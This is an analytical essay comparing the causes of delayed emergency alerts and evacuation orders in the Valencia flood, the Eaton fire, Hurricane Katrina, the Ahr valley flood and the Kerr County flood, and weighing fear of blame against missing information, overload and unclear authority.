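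Mazón announced his resignation as president in November 2025 but kept his seat in the regional parliament. Marco (2026), in *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, describes him as a kind of "potential suspect" in the case. In September 2026, Mazón again denied direct responsibility and pointed to Pradas, according to Barrionuevo (2026) in *Mazón vuelve a lavarse las manos con la DANA*.

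Ruiz Tobarra is investigating the formal suspects, Pradas and Argüeso, for reckless homicide and injury. In Spain an investigating judge gathers evidence and decides whether a case should go further, so her conclusions are not verdicts, and no court has convicted anyone. El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses más la instrucción* (2026) reports that she extended the investigation by six months in September 2026. She was still issuing rulings in November.

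The main defence is that national bodies did not pass on vital information, and it has some support. Suárez testified that the river authority had a representative on the committee and that nobody there mentioned the 18:43 reading. But the authority's president, Miguel Polo, has argued that the region already received the data automatically, so repeating it would have been redundant.

Pradas's lawyers wanted Bernabé's phone records to establish what each administration knew. According to Diari La Veu's *DANA* (2026), the judge refused in September 2026 because Bernabé is only a witness and cannot be forced to hand them over. The judge also called the lawyers' argument a "clear displacement and evasion of responsibilities", since the flood plan made its directors responsible for watching the ravines. A higher court has upheld the judge's refusal to investigate Bernabé and Polo.

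Mazón also denies that the late alert affected the deaths. That must be true for some victims, because people had died in Utiel before the committee had a text to send, but it is hard to believe for all of them. The water was still spreading when it destroyed a bridge in Picanya at 19:25, 47 minutes after the staff received the agreed text. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ruiz Tobarra found "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, on the city's southern edge.

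No one knows how many people an earlier alert would have saved, and Suárez declined to guess. The number depends heavily on the alert's wording. According to Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*, the judge considers confinement the wrong measure for ground floors and garages. If she is right, the text ready at 18:38 could have kept drivers off the roads but left other people in danger. Suárez's first draft, which officials softened to avoid panic, would probably have served the towns along the Poyo better, even though he wrote it for a different threat.

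### Which causes fit the record?

The region was dealing with two dangers at once, and the delay looks different for each.

For the Poyo, missing information explains much of the delay. Suárez says the 18:43 reading never reached the full committee. Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert* reports that regional staff received it but did not pass it on. According to Suárez, they assumed the river authority would handle it. But the head of emergencies was aware of the danger. In a video described in TodoAlicante's *Judge Receives Remaining Videos from Cecopi* (2025), she says that the ravine worries her most.

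Overload helps to explain how such a warning got lost. AEMET called the region at 18:09 and 18:10, but nobody answered. Firefighters who had been watching the Poyo left at about 14:30, and the emergency centre found out days later. Software that mapped the emergency calls and combined them with the rain warnings could have alerted the committee to the Poyo before 18:43. Suárez asked for tools that analyse incidents rather than single calls.

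Neither cause explains the delay in acting on the danger from the dam. The committee knew about that danger, and Suárez had proposed an alert by about 17:40. Staff had the agreed text at 18:38, but the alert took another 93 minutes to go out. A faster forecast of the Poyo might have added urgency, but officials already had a reason to send an alert and the text for it.

**Disbelief** may have played a part. Mazón had told the press at about 13:00 that the storm would ease by 18:00, the time AEMET's red warnings were then due to end. Suárez doubts that anyone in the room grasped how severe the impact would be. But officials who discussed evacuating tens of thousands of people evidently took the danger from the dam seriously. At a later hearing of the Congreso de los Diputados, a deputy also reminded the official in charge of firefighters that he had told the judge he knew of a grave risk four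 hours before the alert.

**Unclear authority** is a fairly good explanation for the consultation and the legal doubts, although the plan named a single director. Pradas questioned what she could order, other officials wanted the mayors involved, and the staff waited for her permission. Officials could easily have settled part of this beforehand. A Catalan deputy and former mayor told Suárez that mayors in Catalonia simply receive a notice shortly before the public alert.

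Fear of blame could explain the same behaviour. An official who worries about causing alarm may be thinking of people crushed on a staircase or of the next day's headlines, and one who worries about exceeding her powers may fear being taken to court. Sharing the decision with mayors would also have shared the blame for a needless alert. But none of the messages or testimony described here shows an official holding back the alert while talking about criticism or about who should sign it. The quarrels afterwards don't supply that evidence, because people facing prison or the end of a career would probably shift blame whatever had caused the delay.

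Overload and poor communication are therefore the best-supported reasons why the committee missed the Poyo. Legal doubt and consultation best explain the final 93 minutes, and fear of blame may have caused both. The evidence could still change, since the committee made no official recording of its meeting and the judge is still hearing witnesses.

### After the disaster

The region has since sent alerts much earlier. On 28 September 2025, it sent one at 15:28, shortly after AEMET issued a red warning and before a storm arrived. According to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025), Ruiz Tobarra asked for a report on that alert.

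Storm Adam was a larger test in October 2026. On the 18th, Euronews' *Southern Valencia coast on alert as storm Adam may dump 300 mm* (2026) reported a forecast of up to 300 millimetres in 12 hours. By early the next morning, some Valencian towns had received more than 450 millimetres since midnight, according to Tiempo & Radar's *DANA Adam* (2026). The region reportedly sent six phone alerts and began committee meetings two days ahead. El Plural's *La borrasca Adam deja una víctima mortal, inundaciones y cientos de incidencias* (2026) reported one death on the afternoon of the 18th, in Catalonia, but that was before the heaviest rain in Valencia.

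This is what one would expect if the scandal had made a missed alert much worse for officials than a needless one, since in the action-threshold model that lowers the probability of danger at which they act. One would also expect it if officials had simply learned from the flood. By 2026 the region had a different president and staff who had lived through the earlier flood, and everyone involved knew what ES-Alert was. Suárez told the inquiry that Spain's regions now use the system heavily, with Andalusia and Catalonia among the heaviest users. Officials in those two regions were not suspects in the Valencia case, so fear of that investigation is at most part of the explanation, though they could see what had happened to Pradas.

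The two storms are also not directly comparable. Adam's heaviest Valencian rain fell along the southern coast, where forecasters had expected it, while in 2024 the water came down a ravine into towns where little rain had fallen. To separate the effects of fear and learning, researchers would need the times of forecasts and alerts for many storms, including those that did no harm, in regions with and without a recent scandal.

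## Why did west Altadena's evacuation order come at 3:25 a.m.?

The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in a canyon above Altadena, a community in Los Angeles County. It destroyed more than 9,400 buildings and killed 19 people. All but one of the deaths were west of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through Altadena, according to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds 'no failure' by officials*. Residents east of the street got their first orders to leave at 7:26 p.m. The first orders for the west side went out at 3:25 a.m., almost exactly eight hours later.

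Officials in Valencia had a text ready 93 minutes before the alert went out. In Altadena, the main dispute is over when commanders knew, or should have known, that the west side was in danger.

### The night by the clock

The most detailed account of the decisions is Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026). The county fire department initiated the investigation and the county's lawyers hired Citygate, so the firm was working for the organisation whose decisions it judged. Most of the times below come from its report, and the others come from Los Angeles County's summary of an earlier review by the consultancy McChrystal Group.

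| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground the aircraft |
| 6:48 | The county tells 12 zones, none of them west of Lake Avenue, to be alert |
| 7:26 | The first evacuation orders cover seven zones, five of them in Altadena |
| 9:00 | The orders now reach Lake Avenue from the east |
| 9:08 to 9:52 | The fire makes a large move west across the mountain slopes, out of the commanders' sight |
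| 11:20 | The wind at Rubio Canyon, above Altadena, starts to turn into line with the canyon |
| 11:30 and 11:32 | The chief of field operations texts the incident commander about two evacuation zones |
| 12:55 a.m. | A sheriff's unit reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue, the first such fire that damage records confirm |
| 2:18 | Radio reports describe the fire moving west along the foothills |
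| 2:33 | A police officer reports a whole block on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| About 3:00 | The command post tells the county's emergency office which zones to alert |
| 3:25 | The county orders 12 Altadena zones west of Lake Avenue to evacuate |
| 5:13 | Satellite data place the main fire front one block west of Lake Avenue |

The commanders expected the fire to go east. A 1993 fire in the same mountains had spread east first, and so did this one. The commanders thought the early orders, which stopped at Lake Avenue, left a large buffer on the western side. Between 9:26 and 11:11 p.m. they ordered one zone after another to evacuate in the towns to the east, where houses were burning.

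They were also dealing with other emergencies. The Palisades fire had been burning across the county since the morning, and at 10:30 p.m. the Eaton fire's incident commander left to take charge of a third fire. Around midnight, a security supervisor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a space research centre west of Altadena, warned of a catastrophe if any of four buildings there caught fire. People at the command post spent about two hours on that concern. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., crews handled about 30 new building fires.

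### What did the texts ask for?

McChrystal Group's September 2025 review suggested that the commanders might have missed a much earlier request. Fire department staff in the field recalled telling the command post shortly before midnight that evacuation orders should go out for all of Altadena's foothills as far as La Cañada, the next city to the west. Staff at the command post did not recall this. If the texts sent at 11:30 p.m. were part of that request, the county took 3 hours and 55 minutes to act on it.

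Citygate Associates later obtained the texts. The chief of field operations had called the incident commander at 11:24 and talked for about six minutes, then texted two zone numbers with the message "Add those zones." The commander replied that they were already in the queue. The chief answered, "All along the foothill." Both zones are in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire, and the county had already ordered their evacuation at 11:08.

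McChrystal Group then corrected its account in *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), which states that the texts do not confirm any discussion of evacuating Altadena's foothills. The amendment left the review's findings and recommendations unchanged.

So there is no proof that the 3 hours and 55 minutes were a delay in answering a request. The texts don't rule out the request either, because they show what the chief typed after the call, not what the two people said during it. Citygate argues that a chief whose request had not been acted on would have raised it again. Phone records show five more calls between the two over the next three hours, and neither reported discussing western Altadena in them. That is a fairly good argument, but it relies on the memories of the people whose conduct was in question for what was said in those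 calls.

### Where the time went

It is useful to count the delay from 11:30 p.m., even without a request, because by then the fire had moved west on the slopes and the wind was turning. The 235 minutes from then until the 3:25 a.m. alert fall into four parts.

| Interval | Minutes | What was happening | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 p.m. to 12:55 a.m. | 85 | The fire burned high on the slopes, unseen from the command post | Satellite maps and wind data |
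| 12:55 to 2:18 | 83 | Reports of fires near Lake Avenue accumulated while most attention stayed on the east | Someone, or some software, plotting the reports |
| 2:18 to about 3:00 | 42 | Commanders worked out which zones to evacuate | Groups of zones agreed beforehand |
| About 3:00 to 3:25 | 25 | County staff prepared and sent the alerts | More trained staff and fewer steps |

In the time budget, detection and analysis account for most of the first 168 minutes. The decision took at most 42 minutes and sending the alert took 25, so the alert went out 67 minutes after the radio report.

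A chief at the command post heard the 2:18 report and, according to Citygate, recognised at once that the west side needed evacuation orders. The chief and a representative of the county's emergency office then chose 13 zones for orders and six more for warnings, which advise people to leave but do not require it. Citygate does not explain why this took until about 3:00. The commanders may have been checking the report or dealing with other calls, but 42 minutes is a long time for a decision that nobody is known to have opposed.

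The last 25 minutes were spent mostly on issuing the alerts rather than on judgment. The representative passed the list to the county's emergency operations centre, where other staff wrote and sent the alerts. WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports that McChrystal Group found this process slow and convoluted, and that it involved leaders from several departments. The county had signed the contract for new alert software only in November, and four people knew how to use it. Los Angeles County's summary of the review nevertheless concludes that the software change did not appear to cause significant problems.

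### Was the order late?

Four inquiries have examined the night, and their answers depend largely on what they compare the order with.

Citygate compared the order's timing with the position of the main fire front. It interviewed 14 people from the fire department, the sheriff's department and the emergency office, and checked their accounts against phone records, dispatch logs, alert records and satellite maps. The front was still two blocks east of Lake Avenue at 3:53 a.m. and had crossed it by 5:13, so the 3:25 order came up to 108 minutes before the crossing. Citygate concluded that the commanders could not reasonably have ordered the west side out sooner. The Los Angeles County Fire Department said in its announcement, *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), that the orders "were not delayed".

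The front is a poor measure of danger in this fire because wind carried embers well ahead of it. A whole block west of Lake Avenue was burning 52 minutes before the order. Some people also needed far more time to leave than others. At 4:00 a.m., deputies and firefighters began emptying a retirement community two blocks west of the avenue, which took several hours because many residents could not manage the stairs. For those residents, 108 minutes would have been too short even if the front had been the only threat.

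Not every western zone got its order at 3:25 a.m. Joy Chen, who runs a network of fire survivors, told HeySoCal that her alert came at 5:45 a.m., half an hour after the fire front had crossed Lake Avenue (*Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions*). Altadena for Accountability objected that Citygate had relied on the recollections and records of department insiders. Citygate did read residents' published accounts and found some very credible, but it interviewed only county staff.

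The California State Auditor used a different measure. The audit's scope, set out in the auditor's *Los Angeles Fires*, included whether residents received evacuation notices in time. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports the results, which the auditor released on 1 December. In the Eaton fire, nine groups of zones got phone alerts about their evacuation orders only once the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. All 19 people who died in the fire were in those zones.

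We can't tell from this overlap how many people an earlier alert would have saved. The fire moved fastest where the alerts came latest, so those areas would probably have had more deaths anyway. Most of the 31 people who died in the Eaton and Palisades fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities, and some might not have been able to leave without help. The auditors cited the fire's speed, the severe winds and the lack of information from the air as reasons officials struggled to tell which areas were at risk.

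California's governor commissioned the broadest inquiry from the Fire Safety Research Institute, a non-profit. Its first report, in November 2025, was a timeline that drew on radio recordings, photographs, weather reports and witness statements, according to UL Research Institutes' *Southern California Fires Timeline Report Released*. The Los Angeles Times reported that the timeline shows the fire spreading west as early as 9:30 p.m. and includes several radio calls, from 10:22 onwards, describing it moving towards North Lake Avenue. The first of those calls came five hours before the west side's evacuation order.

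Citygate found nothing in the radio traffic at around 11:24 to suggest that conditions were worsening west of Lake Avenue. This is compatible with the institute's timeline, because a fire moving towards the avenue from the east has not yet reached the other side. But the evacuation orders stopped at Lake Avenue, and a fire heading for the edge of the evacuated area is a good reason to extend it. The timeline therefore weakens Citygate's claim that nobody could reasonably have acted sooner.

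The institute's final report came out in October 2026. *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds* (Becker, 2026) describes a 723-page study with interviews of nearly 300 people from 22 agencies and conversations with another 200 residents. The report does not attribute the disaster to a single agency or decision. Some agencies had not supplied complete information, and some operational records were sparse. These gaps matter because the dispute is over minutes, and a missing log could change the estimate of when the commanders first knew.

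### What better detection could have changed

Aircraft crews fighting a fire normally tell commanders where it is going. After the aircraft landed, the people at the command post had to rely on what ground crews could see at night through thick smoke. At 12:56 a.m. the chief of field operations was standing about a mile east of Lake Avenue and could see perhaps 50 to 75 yards. The most important part of the fire was on a ridge 1,200 feet above.

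Satellites were still recording the fire. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, makes heat maps of wildfires from satellites and drones every 15 to 45 minutes. Citygate later used these maps to reconstruct the night, but the commanders did not have them at the time. The maps show that by 1:07 a.m. the fire was burning most intensely at the top of the ridge and heading for Rubio Canyon, and by 1:34 it was coming down into the canyon.

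If the commanders had reacted to the 1:34 map as they did to the radio report at 2:18, and had taken the same 67 minutes, the alerts would have gone out 44 minutes sooner, at 2:41. If they had reacted to the 1:07 map, the alerts would have gone out 71 minutes sooner, at 2:14. Both gains are slightly overstated because they leave out the time needed to produce a map and get it to the command post.

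The maps from before 10 p.m. showed the fire moving west high on the mountain, with no flames yet coming down into the communities below. A commander with those maps who was willing to act on weaker evidence might have evacuated west Altadena before 11 p.m. Another might reasonably have waited to see where the fire went while houses were burning in Sierra Madre.

A forecast of the fire's spread might have helped with that choice. Citygate doubts it because spread models work for vegetation but not for streets of houses, and because they need regular observations of the real fire to correct them, which the grounded aircraft could not supply. The first limitation mattered less until about 2 a.m., because the fire threatening west Altadena was still mostly burning brush in the canyons and the question was when it would reach the edge of the community. The satellite maps could have supplied at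 least some of the missing observations.

Wind data might have been just as useful. Weather stations recorded the shift at Rubio Canyon from 11:20 p.m., but their readings didn't reach the command post either. Software that combined the shift with the fire's position could perhaps have warned before midnight that west Altadena was at risk. It is unclear how confident that warning would have been. The winds were stronger than anything most of the crews had seen, and the fire had no local precedent, so a model trained on earlier fires might have wrongly predicted, as the commanders did, that it would stay mainly in the east.

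Even without a forecast, anyone who had mapped the reports from the ground would have had reason to ask why the evacuation orders still stopped at Lake Avenue. From about 10:15 p.m. the dispatch centre was passing emergency calls to the chief of field operations, who had to find crews for them. A battalion chief reported a building on fire west of the avenue at 11:49, somebody reported burning bushes there at 12:35, and the confirmed house fire followed at 12:55. By 1:00 a.m., more than two hours before the alert, sheriff's deputies were evacuating people west of the avenue in person.

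There were also reasons to discount the reports. Damage records do not confirm any of the building fires that callers reported west of the avenue before 12:55, and Citygate thinks falling power lines or branches, not embers, started many of the fires ahead of the front before midnight. That would have been a fair reason not to treat a single call as proof that the fire had spread, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger. Los Angeles County's timeline records gusts of 77 miles an hour at midnight, and in such a wind one burning house threatens the next, however it caught fire.

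Citygate recommends that commanders facing a very dangerous fire immediately appoint a specialist whose only job is to study information about the fire and advise on whether the strategy is working. The fire department supports this. It has also adopted FireGuard and is testing another satellite service, OroraTech, to track fires and embers when aircraft cannot fly. These changes address the largest part of the 235 minutes but would not have affected the final 25.

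### Who could have ordered the west side out?

On the night of the fire, a "unified command" of the county fire and sheriff's departments, the city of Pasadena and the national forest chose the evacuation zones. The county's emergency office had a representative at the command post and sent alerts only when the command told it to. It received no instruction to send one for the Eaton fire between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m.

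The written rules were less clear than this practice. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), its presentation to the county's governing board, calls the policies on who decides evacuation warnings and orders "unclear and contradictory". According to Los Angeles County's *LA County Releases After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies*, the board commissioned the review, and the consultants interviewed 147 people and held six listening sessions with residents. They found no single point of failure and recommended rewriting the county code to clarify each department's role. Citygate described how the chain of command operated but did not examine whether another office could have started an evacuation on its own.

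Unclear authority may help explain the hour before the command post received the radio report. It probably did not cause the 67-minute delay afterward, because by then everyone seems to have known who was responsible for picking the zones and who for sending the alerts. The sheriff's department was part of the unified command, and its deputies were already moving people out west of Lake Avenue before the report, but this did not lead to an alert. Clearer rules might have prompted a deputy to request one, or allowed the emergency office to propose one. This is only an inference, and deputies in the middle of a rescue may simply have had no time to report back.

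Without any new information, the commanders could also have warned west Altadena long before they were sure enough to order people out. In January 2025 the county had no policy of warning the zones next to an evacuated one, although commanders sometimes did so during the fire. Under such a policy, residents just west of Lake Avenue would have got a warning by 9:00 p.m., when the orders reached the other side of the street. That is 6 hours and 25 minutes before their own order, and far more time than satellite maps could have saved. The policy would have covered only the nearest zones, and many people would probably have stayed home after a warning, especially because posts saying "The fire is moving east" were spreading on social media. But the warning would have told them that officials thought the fire might come their way.

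### Did anyone hold back for fear of blame?

None of the accounts described here shows an official delaying west Altadena's order for fear of criticism. Commanders had ordered about 30 other zones to evacuate before midnight, some before the fire arrived, which they would have been unlikely to do if they feared blame for a needless order. When they finally learned that the fire was moving west, they started work on the order immediately, and nobody is known to have asked for more certainty or someone else's signature.

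The nearest thing to evidence that fear of blame delayed the order is Citygate's mention of "considerable discussion" early in the evening between the commanders and some of the eastern cities about how many people to displace and when. Such caution could equally come from fear of complaints or from concern about crowded roads and frail residents. In any case, the discussion was about the eastern side of the fire, where Sierra Madre and Arcadia got their first orders hours before west Altadena did.

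Blame may have delayed the order less directly. Altadena has no city government, so it had no mayor to answer for a missed order, while officials from several neighbouring cities came and went at the command post. In the action-threshold model, an official with a small share of the blame waits longer, and several county departments would have shared the blame for leaving out west Altadena. However, a mayor at the command post might have helped just by asking about the west side, even without fearing blame. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

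Missing information and overload explain the delay much better. The commanders lacked the satellite maps and the wind readings, and the reports they did have came in among dozens of others. Their reliance on the 1993 fire probably made those reports easier to discount. These causes account for most of the 168 minutes before the radio report, while slow procedures explain at least the last 25 minutes before the alert.

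Still, these inquiries were poorly suited to detecting fear of blame. McChrystal Group's review was explicitly not meant to investigate or assess blame. Citygate worked under the direction of the county's lawyers, who kept its working papers confidential. Officials had little reason to tell either firm that they had been worried about their own position. The published texts cover only a few minutes of the night.

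The state attorney general may be able to learn more. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* confirms that the attorney general has opened an investigation into the county's response, but no result is publicly known. Residents want this civil rights investigation to establish whether the county treated people differently because of age, race, disability or income. Citygate found no sign that it did. The attorney general can compel the county to hand over records, which could include messages in which officials discussed west Altadena before they knew what would happen there.

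## Did fear of blame delay other emergency orders?

No official in Valencia or at the Eaton fire is on record as holding back an order for fear of criticism. In August 2005, however, a newspaper reported that the mayor of New Orleans was reluctant to order an evacuation before Hurricane Katrina because the city might be liable to businesses. Warnings and orders also came late in the floods in Germany's Ahr valley in 2021 and in Kerr County, Texas, in 2025, but no similar report is known about either.

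### New Orleans, August 2005

Forecasters shifted Hurricane Katrina's predicted track towards Louisiana on Friday 26 August, and the storm came ashore at about 6 a.m. on Monday. Both the governor, Kathleen Blanco, and the mayor of New Orleans, Ray Nagin, had the power to order an evacuation. Nagin called for a voluntary evacuation on Saturday and ordered the city's first mandatory one on Sunday morning. A select committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that the two had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but waited until 19 hours before landfall to order a mandatory evacuation.

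Much of that 37-hour gap was deliberate. Under the state's evacuation plan, the coastal parishes (Louisiana's counties) were to leave first, starting 50 hours before landfall. New Orleans was to wait until about 30 hours before, so that its traffic would not trap people coming from the coast. According to a PBS chronology, Nagin said on Saturday that he would follow this plan. The 30-hour mark fell at midnight on Saturday night, so the plan accounts for 26 of the 37 hours. The House committee puts the order at about 11 a.m. on Sunday and a Senate committee puts it at about 9:30, so the plan leaves roughly 10 hours unexplained. It may not justify all of the first 26 hours either, because the governor had opened all lanes of the main highways to outbound traffic at 4 p.m. on Saturday, eight hours ahead of the plan. An order that afternoon might not have caused the jams the planners feared.

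The evidence that Nagin feared liability is thin. The House committee wrote that on Saturday afternoon, "according to news reports", he was consulting city lawyers about liability to businesses for lost revenue. Its footnote cites a single article in the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. The Patriot Post, a partisan website, has what appears to be a passage from that article, in which Nagin hesitates because hotels and other firms that had to close might hold the city liable. The passage is a reporter's summary, not a quotation, but it dates from before the levees broke, when nobody yet needed an excuse, so it is better evidence than most of what came later.

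Nagin's own later explanations were different:

- In February 2006 he testified under oath that he had wanted to be sure of the city's legal authority and to avoid harming hospital patients. He said he made the final decision on Saturday evening, after speaking to the director of the National Hurricane Center. In the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2007), Senator Susan Collins objects that one of his staff remembered him saying "make it happen" on Saturday morning.
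- In May 2006, during his re-election campaign, he took responsibility for not ordering the evacuation earlier and said he had depended too much on the state and federal governments, according to WUSF (2006).
- In NPR's *Remembering The Eye Of The Storm* (2010), he called the storm "deceptive" and said the legal papers took time. He conceded that he could have given the order during a window of about eight hours overnight, but doubted it would have helped, since most people were asleep.

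He gave lawsuits as a reason in none of these answers, though he would hardly have volunteered it.

The Senate committee's report attributes the delay mainly to lack of preparation. According to its chapter *Pre-Storm Evacuations* (2006), the city spent nearly 24 hours on legal and logistical questions that it could have settled years before. Officials had to work out who would be exempt, how to enforce the order and what transport they had. The city attorney sent round a draft late on Saturday night, and at midnight officials were still discussing whether to exempt nursing homes. The first draft already exempted working hotels and their guests. This exemption fits the newspaper story, because it would have removed much of the risk of claims from hotels, but it would also make sense if many tourists had no way to leave.

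The best-documented cause of the last hours of delay is that nobody had an order ready. Fear of liability may have contributed, either by making Nagin hesitate or by making his lawyers more careful. Doubt about a legal power is hard to separate from fear of the consequences of using it, as with the Valencia minister who asked whether she could confine people.

Officials in neighbouring parishes spoke more openly about what made them hesitate. Larry Ingargiola, who ran emergency preparedness in St. Bernard Parish, told Senate staff that the "big decision" was "monetary". A mandatory order would close three refineries, and each would cost over a million dollars to shut down and another million to restart. In hindsight, he thought he might have called for people to leave on Thursday, but Thursday was sunny and they would have thought he was "crying wolf", which he described as "your biggest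 fear". He feared that people would not believe the next warning. That fear would make an official wait for stronger evidence before acting, as fear of blame would, though the two are not quite the same.

The House committee also noticed that many officials seemed to be "bending over backward to avoid using the term mandatory". They announced "precautionary", "highly recommended" and "highly suggested" evacuations instead. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish, said his parish would never call an evacuation mandatory because it could not enforce one.

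Plaquemines Parish faced similar industrial costs and still ordered everyone out at 9 a.m. on Saturday, a day before New Orleans. Local officials estimated that 93% to 98% of people left, and the parish had three deaths. But the comparison is imperfect, because Plaquemines extends into the Gulf and the plan required it to leave early. More than 70,000 people stayed in New Orleans. Many had no car, and the city's buses took them only as far as the Superdome, a stadium in the city. An earlier order would have changed little for them without buses out of town, but it could have helped others, including the residents of at least one nursing home that could not find bus drivers by the time the order came.

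### The Ahr valley, July 2021

On the afternoon of 14 July 2021, the environment agency of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate forecast that the river Ahr would reach about five metres at Altenahr, where the record was 3.7 metres. In the early evening it cut the forecast to about four metres, then raised it again to nearly seven. Shortly after 11 p.m. the district of Ahrweiler told people living within 50 metres of the river to leave. By then the flood had wrecked villages upstream. It killed 135 people in the district, according to DW's *German prosecutors drop probe over 2021 deadly flooding* (2024).

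The head of the district administration, Jürgen Pföhler, had overall responsibility for a disaster of this size, but another official led the command post. According to a document published by the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, the state parliament, this official was there throughout, while Pföhler was there only from about 7 p.m. until about 8, when he finished work on a press release. After that he kept in touch by phone and text message. The post was only partly staffed, so some people did two jobs at once. They were trying to find divers, helicopters and outside crews as well as warn residents.

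Prosecutors investigated both men for negligent homicide but dropped the case in April 2024 because, DW reports, they did not have enough evidence that faster action would have prevented the deaths. In the minutes of a committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament (*Kurzprotokoll 48. Sitzung*), a witness attributes 12 deaths at a home for disabled people solely to a warning that came too late for an evacuation. He and the prosecutors could both be right, because prosecutors have to prove that a particular failure caused a particular death. The order's wording also mattered, because the home was in the zone that planners expect to flood once in a century but well outside the 50-metre strip. The same order would not have covered it even if it had come hours earlier.

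The state parliament's inquiry collected more than a million electronic files, and the parties disagreed about what the files meant. Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster* reports the opposition's view that human error led to missed warnings and failed evacuations. The spokesman for the Free Voters, an opposition party, described a wider "failure of state structures".

Whether Pföhler feared blame is unknown, partly because he declined to testify to the inquiry. He may have left the command post after an hour to avoid a hard decision, but he may also have trusted the person in charge or not understood how bad the flood would be. He had arrived soon after the agency lowered its forecast, which could have reassured him.

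### Kerr County, July 2025

In Kerr County, the warning came in time, but the people who could have acted on it were asleep. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) found that forecasters issued a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July, they sent a flash flood warning to phones without needing any local official's approval. The Guadalupe River reached flood stage at Hunt at about 3 a.m., 106 minutes after the warning, and peaked at 37.5 feet at 5:10 a.m. The flood killed 117 people in the county, including 37 children.

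Under Texas law, the county judge, Rob Kelly, could have ordered an evacuation. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Kelly and the county's emergency coordinator, William Thomas, told state legislators they were asleep as the water rose. Kelly was out of town and Thomas was at home sick, according to Lathan and Murphy's *Rural Texas county's top leaders were asleep, out of town* (2025). The sheriff, Larry Leitha, had gone to bed unworried. He first heard of the flood at about 4:20 a.m., 186 minutes after the phone warning, according to KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025).

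Forecasters called Thomas at 3:39 a.m. and the sheriff's office three times in the next few minutes, but none of the calls got through, according to the inspector general's review. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and Thomas at 6:19. Not all county officials had an account on the weather service's chat system, where a meteorologist had described central Kerr County as "an area to watch" at 12:56 a.m.

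Most of the delay in sending one alert that night may have come after it was approved, although the dispatcher's first response looks like hesitation. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter in Hunt asked for an alert through CodeRED, the county's own phone system, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. In KSAT's *One month after Hill Country flooding, what have we discovered* (2025), the sheriff says the approval took one minute and the alert went out at 5:01, but KSAT found no record of any alert before 5:34. If the sheriff is right about the approval, the alert went out between 38 and 71 minutes after somebody had made the decision.

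Those minutes came too late for Hunt, but could have mattered in Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream, where the river reached flood stage at about 6 a.m. An alert at 4:23 would have given people there about 97 minutes. The weather service was slow there too. It sent its first flash flood warning to phones for Kerrville at 5:34, about 26 minutes before flood stage. It had issued a river flood warning at 3:33, but that type of warning does not go to phones.

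The inspector general reviewed the weather service, not the county, so the review does not explain why the county had nobody watching the river. Part of the reason may be that little harm had followed earlier warnings. Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026) counts eight flash flood warnings for that stretch of river since 2020, none followed by mass casualties. In neighbouring Kendall County, a state official had told the emergency coordinator to be alert overnight and pay attention to campgrounds. That coordinator was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling" and kept in touch with the sheriff's office until morning, according to Texas Tribune's *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep* (2025). It is unclear whether Kerr County got a similar call. Kelly said on the day, "We didn't know this flood was coming," as quoted by the Texas Tribune (2025).

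Earlier choices also mattered. El Periódico USA (2025) reports that the county's emergency plan named no clear backup for absent leaders. In 2021 a county commissioner had asked "What's the benefit?" of a system that can send messages to every phone in an area, according to Good Morning America. These are signs of poor preparation, not evidence that anyone delayed an order to avoid criticism. For most of that night, officials had not begun deciding whether to issue an order, and a better forecast, from AI or any other source, would not have changed that unless it also woke someone up.

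### The causes compared

The ratings below are judgments about how well the available evidence supports each cause. They do not measure how many minutes each one cost.

| Cause | New Orleans, 2005 | Ahr valley, 2021 | Kerr County, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Weak: officials knew of the danger by Saturday | Moderate: the forecast fell for a time in the evening | Moderate: no river gauges upstream of Hunt on the South Fork |
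| Unread warning | None found | Moderate: opposition parties say officials missed warnings | Strong: top officials were asleep and calls failed |
| Unclear authority | Moderate: the law was clear, but the mayor checked his powers and had no order ready | Moderate: one official had overall responsibility and another ran the response | Weak: reportedly no named backup, but approval for the alert took a minute |
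| Overload | Weak: many tasks at once, but a day or more to do them | Moderate: a partly staffed command post | Moderate: flood calls to dispatchers from about 3:30 a.m. |
| Fear of blame | Weak to moderate: one newspaper report from the time | None found | None found |

Lack of preparation contributed to most of the problems in the table, though it has no row of its own. New Orleans had no draft order, and Kerr County apparently had no arrangement for a night when its leaders were away or asleep. Fear of blame could in principle explain these gaps, since an official who never prepares an order is less likely to have to sign one. A more ordinary explanation is that preparing for rare disasters wins few votes and is easy to postpone.

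### The officials who waited and were right

"None found" is weak evidence that fear of blame was absent, because people rarely record such a motive. If Nagin feared lawsuits, the only known evidence of it is one sentence by a reporter. Investigators also tend to ask what officials knew and when, because they can check the answers against logs. They ask much less often what officials were afraid of.

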